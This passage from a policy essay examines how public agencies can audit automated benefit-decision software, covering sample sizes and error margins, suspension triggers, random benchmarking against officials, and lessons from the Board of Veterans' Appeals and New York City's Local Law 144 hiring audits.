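The sample of 1,825 claims is less than 2% of the example agency's caseload. If the three panel members each spend 20 minutes on a claim, the audit takes 1,825 hours a year, compared with 33,333 for one official to review every claim. An agency with a million claims would need almost the same sample. A small office with 5,000 claims a year would save much less, because it would have to check about 1,340 of them, more than a quarter.

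| What the auditors measure | Claims in the sample | Error rate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,825 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Grants | 1,277 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| Denials | 548 | 10% | 2.5 |
| A group that makes up 5% of claimants | 91 | 5% | 4.5 |

Based on the figure for denials, the software wrongly denies about 2,250 to 3,750 people a year. That range is wide, but perfect data on 300 appeals could only narrow the number to between 240 and 29,940.

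The sample needs extra claims from the small group, as it did in the test before launch. If the group is self-employed people, raising the number of their claims in the sample from 91 to about 460 cuts the margin of error to two percentage points.

The auditors then have to weight the results by each group's share of the caseload. Suppose salaried people file 95% of claims and self-employed people file 5%, and the software gets 4.5% of the salaried claims and 14.5% of the self-employed claims wrong. The true overall error rate is 0.95 × 4.5% + 0.05 × 14.5%, or 5%. If the auditors pooled the enlarged sample without weighting it, they would report 6.6%, because self-employed people are overrepresented in it. An agency that published only the correct 5% would hide the fact that self-employed people's claims go wrong about three times as often as salaried people's.

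### When the agency has to act

An audit needs error rates that trigger action, and the agency should allow for chance in setting them. If the true error rate is still 5%, a yearly sample of 1,825 cases will show more than 6% about one year in 40, so a 6% trigger for a formal investigation would cause few false alarms. If the true rate rose to 8%, the sample would almost certainly exceed 6%. A sensible level for suspending the software is 8%, because above that the officials would make fewer errors without it.

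Auditors can detect problems sooner if they spread the sample over the year. Suppose the payroll data became corrupted in January and wrongful denials doubled. By the end of March the auditors would have checked about 456 claims and found, on average, 36 errors instead of 23, a difference that would seldom occur by chance.

The causes of the errors matter as much as their number. If faulty payroll matching accounts for 1,000 wrongful denials a year, about 18 of them should turn up in the sample. Paying those 18 people leaves the other 982 unpaid, so the agency has to search its records for every denial that relied on the same matching process and decide those claims again. If there were 4,000 such denials, having one official recheck each would take 1,333 hours.

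If the agency suspended all its software, its officials would make more mistakes than the software did in a normal year, and cases would back up. The agency would usually do better to suspend only the part that failed, such as denials based on payroll matching.

### A random share of claims for officials alone

The panel measures how often the software is wrong, but it can't show whether officials would do better today. The 8% figure will go out of date as the claims, the rules and the staff change. An agency can keep it current by setting aside a random share of new claims for officials to decide without the software. Some American legal scholars call this prospective benchmarking.

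Suppose the example agency sets aside 1,825 claims a year for officials to decide. They would get about 146 wrong, compared with about 91 for the software, so the arrangement would cause about 55 extra mistakes a year. The panel would check both the officials' and the software's decisions, and could estimate the gap between their error rates with a margin of about 1.6 percentage points. It would also find most of the extra mistakes, which the agency could then correct. The arrangement would keep officials in practice at ordinary claims and give the agency a standard to hold a vendor to, even if the vendor won't disclose its code.

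The random draw makes the comparison fair. If an agency lets its offices choose whether to adopt a tool and then compares them, the offices that volunteer may already be better run. An agency that sends a random half of its claims through review to measure the delay could also have the panel check whether reviewers remove more errors than they add.

Officials who have worked beside the software for years may have learned to look only for the problems it flags. They would then often agree with it, and managers would take the agreement as a sign of accuracy. It would help to include officials who decided claims before the software arrived, while the agency still has some. Staff who fear for their jobs may take unusual care over the claims in the benchmark, and those who like the software may copy its patterns. Having officials decide in small teams makes both harder, but also makes the benchmark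 less like ordinary work.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals over veterans' benefits. For years it ran a quality programme much like an audit, in which an elite group of lawyers checked randomly chosen draft decisions and corrected legal errors. The stated aim was to have fewer decisions appealed to the courts and sent back. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) tested the programme using records of more than 500,000 of the board's cases. Because the board chose the drafts at random, the researchers could compare checked cases with unchecked ones, and the checked cases fared no better. The paper concludes that the board used the programme mainly to give Congress an appearance of accuracy.

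No software was involved, and the lawyers were closer to reviewers than to auditors because they corrected individual drafts. The finding therefore counts against routine review at least as much as against audits. Skilled reviewers with a clear legal task made no measurable difference, in an agency whose cases are far harder than an income check. Correcting every error they saw would still have improved only the drafts they checked, whereas an audit is supposed to improve the decisions nobody sampled.

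The study is also a good argument for random selection. If the board had picked the drafts that looked weakest, nobody could have told whether a poor result came from the checking or from the choice of cases.

Ames and colleagues think that neither courts nor managers can fix mass decision-making alone, so they recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better internal management. Their detailed proposals draw on a pilot that David Ames designed when he ran the board's quality review office. He knows the work well from that role, but his involvement is also a reason for someone else to test the proposals.

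### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision software. It covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

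The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

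These audits don't measure mistakes, because nobody evaluates the applications a second time. A tool that chose people by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group, even though it ignored everyone's qualifications. The law therefore requires only one part of what an audit of a benefits office would need to cover.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if it outweighs every other factor or can overrule human judgement, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. As with the "solely automated" loophole, an employer can avoid the audit by saying that its staff give the score less weight.

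Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Employers can use data pooled from other companies, so an audit may include none of their own applicants. The audits appeared in 44 reports, 16% of which used "test data" instead of real applications. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.

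Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 20 people of unrecorded sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women would be 40/120 if the tool rejected them all, lowering the ratio to 0.67, and 60/120 if it selected them all, raising the ratio to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that under assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that putting all the missing people in one group is unrealistic, and under a milder assumption the share was 28%. Auditors are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

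The city's enforcement was no better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who examines public bodies. The department had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

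Local Law 144 is strong evidence that requiring an audit achieves little if the people under audit decide whether they need one, choose the auditor and face no consequences. It is weaker evidence against audits of public agencies. A benefits office can't claim to be outside the system it runs, and it holds every decision in its own records. The panel can also check those decisions against the law, whereas there is rarely an agreed right answer about whom to hire.

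### Who should do the auditing

An agency can audit itself, hire a firm, or submit to a regulator or public auditor.

| | Access to files | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own staff | Full, including informal knowledge of how the office works | Weak, because managers control their jobs and their reports | Can start repairs at once, but only if managers agree |
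| Outside firm | Whatever the contract and the vendor allow | Depends on who hires and pays it | None, unless a law attaches consequences to its findings |
| Regulator or public auditor | Can be full, if the law grants it | Strongest, because the agency doesn't choose or pay it | A regulator may fine or give orders. A public auditor usually recommends |

Outside auditors often struggle to get the information they need. In New York City, employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to build the test data, and that different choices can produce very different results. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to choose methods likely to produce a favorable result. Gerchick and colleagues mention one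 firm that marked tools as having "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), an outside audit of software at a Dutch government agency, lists restricted data and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor among the common obstacles.

Public auditors are more independent but may check only once every few years. In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office told parliament that agencies rarely checked whether their automated decisions were correct. That finding was valuable, but it doesn't replace monthly checks of the decisions. According to Ho and colleagues, Michigan's state auditor criticised the data checks in MiDAS in 2016, after the system had been running for more than two years.

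Auditors also need to know which systems exist. City & State (2023) reported that the New York State Comptroller had found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". City & State (2026) describes a later report from the same office, which raised the issue of the city's reliance on agencies to self-report the AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list is progress, but auditors still can't sample cases from a system that an agency has left off it.

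The best arrangement for the example agency would probably be for its own panel to check the 1,825 claims and for a public auditor to then decide 500 of them again. The software should have made about 25 mistakes in those 500. If the panel had reported 24, the agency could rely on its work. If it had reported 12, the auditor would know that the agency was underreporting its errors and could take over the audit.

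### Where the objections hold

Claimants' advocates rightly object that a low average error rate doesn't help a person whom the agency has wrongly refused. An audit would help the woman with the misread payroll record only if her claim was in the sample or the mistake was part of a pattern. If the auditors spotted the payroll fault and the agency corrected all 1,000 denials the fault had caused, another 2,000 wrongful denials would remain. Appeals would correct 160 of those if one in ten people appealed and 80% of them won. That would leave 1,840, fewer than the 2,100 left when officials review every denial. But this result depends on a third of the mistakes having one recognisable cause. Audits can therefore replace much routine review, but not the right to appeal.

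Local Law 144 shows that the fear of audits becoming paperwork is justified, but most of the law's defects can be fixed. A law can specify what auditors must measure, bar the audited body from choosing the sample, and require a regulator to keep every report in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection partly because employers had been replacing old audits with new ones, which made it hard to see whether a tool had improved. The Board of Veterans' Appeals shows that even a programme with random selection and expert staff can become a way to impress its overseers, so someone has to check periodically whether the audits change anything.

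A harder objection to answer is that auditors may share the officials' blind spots. Fresh evidence exposes mistakes of fact, so a panel that asked for pay slips would have caught Robodebt's false debts. It wouldn't have helped the Dutch parents, whose problem was a harsh rule. Outsiders on the panel might question such a rule, but an audit checks decisions against the existing rules, and only lawyers, courts or lawmakers can deal with a bad rule.

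Agencies can also ignore what auditors find. New York's consumer department agreed to carry out most of the state Comptroller's recommendations, but agreeing doesn't guarantee that it will. The New York City Comptroller describes a follow-up audit of a Manhattan business improvement district that had not carried out all the recommendations of an earlier audit. The city Comptroller called on the city to withhold the district's money, and the district then signed its first contract with the city since 2019. The prospect of losing money apparently had more effect than an audit report, though one case can't prove this.

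Triggers written into law would make findings harder to ignore, since managers would have to suspend the software or explain in public why they hadn't. They would also give managers a strong incentive to keep the measured error rate below the threshold, for example by appointing lenient panel members. That is another reason to let outsiders draw the sample and recheck part of it.

Some supporters of automation object that auditing only the software is unfair, because nobody measures the officials it replaces. Ho and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that American states run call centres for unemployment claims without monitoring how accurate the advice is, and that in 2023 nearly half of denials of food assistance were improper or came without adequate notice. The second figure counts defective letters as errors, so it doesn't mean that half the people refused were eligible,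 but software still shouldn't have to beat that record by a wide margin. If only the software is audited, an agency with a bad manual process can avoid scrutiny by never automating it.

They propose rules that are lighter for small pilots, stricter where more is at stake, and more reliant on continuing checks than on tests before launch. An agency that has never measured its officials' performance could do so while it introduces the software. This answers the complaint without exempting software from scrutiny, and assigning a random share of claims to officials gives the agency the comparison it needs.
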